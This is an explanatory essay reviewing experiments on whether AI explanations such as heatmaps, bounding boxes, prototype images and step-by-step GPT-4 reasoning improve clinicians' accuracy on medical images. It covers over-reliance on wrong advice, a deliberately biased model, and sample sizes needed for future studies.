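Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) included wrong advice in their experiment, which is also among the 13 in the review. They recruited 220 US physicians, most of them still in training. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. For each of eight chest X-rays, the physicians saw the image and a short note about the patient, then a diagnosis from "ChestAId", supposedly a deep-learning tool about as good as an expert. The diagnosis was wrong for two of the X-rays, chosen at random, and correct for the other six. The physicians could accept it, edit it or write their own.

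One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Three radiologists had prepared these explanations because ChestAId was not a real model, so the physicians had no classifier to understand.

| | Boxes | Prototype images |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
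| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 20 seconds | 24 seconds |

The advantage of boxes was highly statistically significant when the advice was correct, but their small disadvantage when it was wrong could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The advice itself had a large effect on accuracy. For one X-ray showing a pneumothorax, 97% of physicians diagnosed it when the advice was pneumothorax, but only 26% did when the advice was pneumonia. Because the advice was assigned at random, it must have caused most of that gap. But the physicians didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so we can't tell how many would have been right without it. There was also no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so boxes might have improved accuracy compared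 with no explanation, or prototypes might have reduced it.

The AI was right 75% of the time, so each group's overall accuracy is a weighted average:

Boxes: 0.75 × 92.8% + 0.25 × 23.6% = 75.5%

Prototypes: 0.75 × 85.3% + 0.25 × 26.1% = 70.5%

A physician who accepted all the advice without looking at an X-ray would have scored 75%. Physicians with boxes scored half a point higher, and those with prototypes scored 4.5 points lower. If physicians behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, those with boxes would score 85.9%, about four points less than if they had accepted all its advice. They would probably behave somewhat differently, but the calculation shows how a group can look accurate while adding little to the AI's accuracy.

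The boxes may just have been more persuasive. Prinster and colleagues found that physicians settled on the AI's diagnosis faster with boxes, even when the advice was wrong. They describe this speed as a measure of reliance without verification.

Persuasion alone doesn't explain the accuracy figures very well. Suppose a physician either copies the advice or ignores it and makes her own diagnosis. The prototype group's results match a physician who copies 59% of the time and is right 64% of the time when she doesn't. To reach, just by copying more, the 92.8% accuracy that physicians had with boxes when the advice was correct, she would have to copy 80% of the time. Her accuracy when the advice was wrong would then drop to 13%, but physicians with boxes were right 23.6% of the time.

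This model is crude, but it suggests that the boxes also helped physicians see what was on the X-ray. The results for individual cases suggest the same. When the advice was correct, 64% of physicians with a box diagnosed a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those with a prototype, while the two groups did equally well on the pneumothorax. A box that points out a fracture usefully informs the doctor about the patient's ribs, but it doesn't improve the doctor's understanding of the AI.

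The physicians didn't seem to notice the format's effect. Their ratings of how useful the advice was and their confidence in their diagnoses did not differ significantly between boxes and prototypes.

The benefit of boxes also depended on the AI's displayed confidence, which ranged from 65% to 94%. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with prototypes only if the displayed confidence was high, and radiologists did so only if it was low. Prinster and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists were especially swayed by boxes shown with high confidence, while radiologists were especially sceptical of prototypes shown with low confidence. However, the radiologists who prepared the material had drawn tighter boxes and chosen more typical prototypes for the high-confidence cases, so the physicians may have been responding to the quality of the boxes and prototypes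 rather than to the displayed confidence.

### When the explanation is better or worse than the advice

Kayser and colleagues had 85 students and doctors each judge 80 chest X-rays with the help of a real AI model. Each participant saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both a heatmap and text. For each X-ray, the model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant chose "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The researchers selected the cases so that the model was right 70% of the time.

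All four conditions used the same image classifier, a DenseNet, but participants were told they were using four different AIs. This kept their opinion of one format from influencing their opinion of the next. Participants who scored in the top 20% received double pay, which gave them a good reason to read all 80 X-rays carefully.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw text with a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. They were more likely to accept wrong advice, which is over-reliance.

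Overall accuracy can easily hide a difference of that size. Losing 7.3 points on the 30% of cases with wrong advice lowers overall accuracy by 2.2 points, and a gain of about three points on the other 70% cancels it. Agreeing with the AI more often raises accuracy when the AI is right but lowers it when the AI is wrong. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

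Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations at the midpoint of the radiologists' ratings for clinical correctness. This produces four cases.

| | AI's advice is wrong | AI's advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Less correct explanation | Revealing: poor reasons for a false atelectasis label help the doctor notice the error | Confusing: poor reasons for a true aspiration label make the doctor doubt it |
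| More correct explanation | Misleading: accurate observations make a false label of bleeding in the lung convincing | Convincing: accurate observations support a true pneumonia label |

An explanation can mislead because true statements can support a false conclusion. For example, "patchy opacity at the right base" correctly describes the 70-year-old man's X-ray whether the patch is pneumonia or an old scar.

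Explanations helped most when their quality matched the quality of the advice (the "revealing" and "convincing" cases). In those cases, a heatmap with text improved accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 7.1 points over text alone. When the quality didn't match, heatmaps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points.

This match mattered less for written explanations. In the confusing cases, participants with text alone were 6.6 points more accurate than those with heatmaps, apparently because a poor written explanation put them off less than a poor heatmap did. This helps when the label is right, but it also means that a poor written explanation gives less warning of a wrong label. In the misleading cases, participants with text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than those with no explanation.

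Some of the effects were no longer significant after the team corrected for testing many comparisons, but the benefit of combining text and heatmaps in the matching cases remained significant. A hospital can't choose to show only matching explanations, since it would first have to know which advice was wrong. But a developer can measure how often explanations get worse when the model makes a mistake, and prefer a format in which they do.

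Participants' preferences were a poor guide to accuracy. They ranked text alone highest on average and heatmaps lowest, and they estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Their time per X-ray also rose when there was more to read, from 36 seconds with no explanation to 43 seconds with text and a heatmap.

These results don't show that participants understood the classifier. A doctor can reasonably reject a pneumonia label because the heatmap highlights the shoulder, without knowing what input the model receives or how it was trained. An explanation that helped participants may also have misrepresented how the model reached its answer.

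### Step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a much more favourable result for text explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist the same 20 cases, with a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The other three saw output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists typed their diagnoses rather than choosing from a list.

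Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Only the second comparison concerns the explanation, because the first includes the benefit of having GPT-4's answer. That comparison was between a long explanation and a short one or none, since the step-by-step output ran to about 190 words, while the single-diagnosis output ran to about 60 and sometimes included a brief reason.

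GPT-4 itself diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. The extra case is 5% of the total, and radiologists followed about 90% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses, so better advice alone could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 percentage points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning. When they kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, and the effect of the reasoning was not significant. They point out that this second analysis leaves out cases in which GPT-4's help made a larger difference. But in some of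 those cases, one format gave radiologists a better answer to copy, so leaving them out is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the explanation.

In a separate analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over a single diagnosis was about the same size but no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.081). The two groups had 23 and 24 radiologists, so a few unusually good readers could affect the result.

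The next table shows how often radiologists followed GPT-4. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations, and the row for the list refers to the list's first diagnosis.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
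| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis, but they accepted correct advice more often with step-by-step reasoning. The 30% figure also rests on only four cases, because GPT-4 was right about the other sixteen.

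The result for the list is surprising, because doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists may see a list of five diagnoses as complete and stop thinking of others. Designers who add alternatives to encourage scepticism could therefore make over-reliance worse.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists, so the radiologists would have scored higher by copying its answer every time. An explanation format that encourages copying will therefore look effective in this kind of experiment, and more so as models improve.

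### Do the two results on text conflict?

Kayser and colleagues warn that text causes over-reliance, while Spitzer and colleagues recommend step-by-step text, but their results differ less than their recommendations. In both experiments, people given more text were more willing to follow the AI, but text alone made them no better at rejecting wrong advice than little or no explanation did. Kayser and colleagues kept the AI equally accurate in every condition, so the extra agreement brought no overall benefit. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, which used GPT-4, the format with the most reasoning also came with the best advice.

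Some of the disagreement may still be real. The GPT-4 experiment used qualified radiologists averaging almost 14 years' experience, whereas most of Kayser's participants were not specialists. Medical students often lack the knowledge that lets a specialist check each step of an argument.

The tasks also differed. GPT-4's reasoning drew on symptoms and test results in the case description, so the radiologists could check many of its steps without interpreting an image. A sentence about a faint opacity is harder to check for someone who can't see it. A radiologist who has to type a diagnosis may also gain more from a suggestion than someone who only has to agree or disagree with one.

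Researchers could settle the question by giving radiologists and non-radiologists the same chest X-rays and the same AI answers, with and without the reasoning. The GPT-4 result is weak evidence about X-rays because none of the cases in that study used an X-ray.

### Radiographers who switch and radiographers who don't

An explanation can affect accuracy only if it changes a clinician's decision. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) recorded the decisions of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers who looked for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. They decided first without AI, then after seeing a heatmap, and again after seeing the AI's diagnosis. The AI was a convolutional network that had done well on its original test images but was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

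| Accuracy | Before AI | After heatmap | After AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heatmap made almost no difference to accuracy overall, and the improvement came when participants learned the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points from the first reading to the last when that answer was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong.

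On examinations that contained an abnormality, the heatmap significantly reduced accuracy, from 66% to 58%, and the AI's diagnosis then raised it to 72%. Students were more affected than qualified radiographers and were more likely to say that the diagnosis had changed their minds (33% of responses, compared with 19%).

These figures are rough. Each participant saw only three examinations, and 43% of participants used a mobile phone, on which a fine fracture line may be invisible. The small screens could be why participants' initial accuracy was about the same as guessing. Every participant also saw the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis, so the study can't show whether a heatmap helps someone who already knows the diagnosis, as users of most tools do.

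The 12 reporting radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' 2024 study were much harder to influence. When asked whether the AI would change their diagnosis, they answered yes in two of 216 responses and maybe in 35. They disagreed completely with the heatmap on 46% of the images in which they had found an abnormality, yet their majority diagnosis matched the AI's on 26 of 30 examinations. The study had no independent record of the correct diagnoses, so we can't tell whether they were right to keep their own. Clinicians who are this hard to influence are unlikely to over-rely on an AI, but they also can't gain much from one that is better than they are.

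Expertise does not consistently predict who benefits more from AI. In Jackson and colleagues' review, nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found it helped non-experts more, and two found it helped experts more. Experts tend to accept less advice, but whether that improves their accuracy depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI.

### Can explanations expose a biased model?

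Regulators have called for explanations partly in the hope that clinicians will notice when a model's reasoning is faulty. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

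PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) describes a study in which clinicians saw six AI predictions, with or without image-based explanations. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to receive explanations and 231 to receive none. Some predictions came from a standard model, and others from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased.

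The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. The standard model improved their accuracy, and adding explanations to its predictions improved it further. The biased model made them less accurate than they were without AI, and Healthcare Dive reports that explanations did not significantly reduce this drop in accuracy.

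This experiment comes closer than the others to testing understanding, because a clinician could learn about a model's systematic bias and use that knowledge on the next patient. If the man's classifier always raises the pneumonia score for portable X-rays, a clinician who sees a series of heatmaps highlighting the "portable" marker should eventually notice the bias. The Michigan clinicians apparently didn't make that inference often enough to protect their patients. Jabbour explains this result by saying that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them.

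Explanations may still help against bias despite this result. The non-significant benefit may be small but real, and six predictions give a clinician few chances to notice a pattern. In a hospital she might see hundreds, but she would also be busier, and nobody would have arranged for the biased cases to appear close together.

### Reading the count of 13 studies

The review's five positive studies are weaker evidence for explanations than they may seem, because they include Gaube's and Prinster's experiments. All the advice in Gaube's experiment was correct. Prinster's compared two kinds of explanation, so it can't show that either was better than none. Jabbour's experiment, which had both a comparison group and a biased model, is among the six that found no effect. The two studies in which explanations made performance worse were about skin cancer and eye examinations. Counting studies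 also gives small ones as much weight as large ones, and a study that found no effect may have had too few participants to detect one.

Jackson and colleagues found more consistent results when the AI was wrong. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that measured this. Three studies, including Prinster's, found that explanations could make clinicians more likely to accept wrong recommendations, but two found that explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust, as good explanations should.

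Evidence from outside imaging is similar. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* describes a study of 41 medical practitioners making decisions about chemotherapy. They were more inclined to accept AI recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations.

For this reason, Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers should stop trying to increase trust in AI and aim for "appropriate trust", in which clinicians accept advice only when they have good reason to. That is a better goal, but most studies can't show whether clinicians have reached it. Only five of the 45 studies measured clinicians' attitudes, their decisions to accept or reject advice, and their performance. Twelve used simulated AI, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

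Measuring performance on wrong advice also takes many more participants than measuring overall performance. Prinster's experiment had 220 physicians but only 429 readings with wrong advice. Researchers would need about 1,200 such readings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change from 25% accuracy. That means 600 physicians per group if each sees two wrong results. The true number would be somewhat higher, because readings by the same physician tend to resemble each other.

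Showing each physician ten wrong results out of 20 would reduce the number of physicians needed to about 120 per group. But physicians who notice that the AI is wrong half the time will stop trusting it and will no longer behave like doctors using a good product. A reasonable compromise is to keep the AI right about three quarters of the time and have each physician read 40 X-rays, half as many as Kayser's participants read, so that each still sees ten wrong results. With staged readings and a comparison group, as in the model script, the researchers could attribute an improvement on the cases the AI got wrong to the explanation. A few questions about what the AI had based its results on would show whether the improvement came from understanding the model or from a second look at the X-ray.
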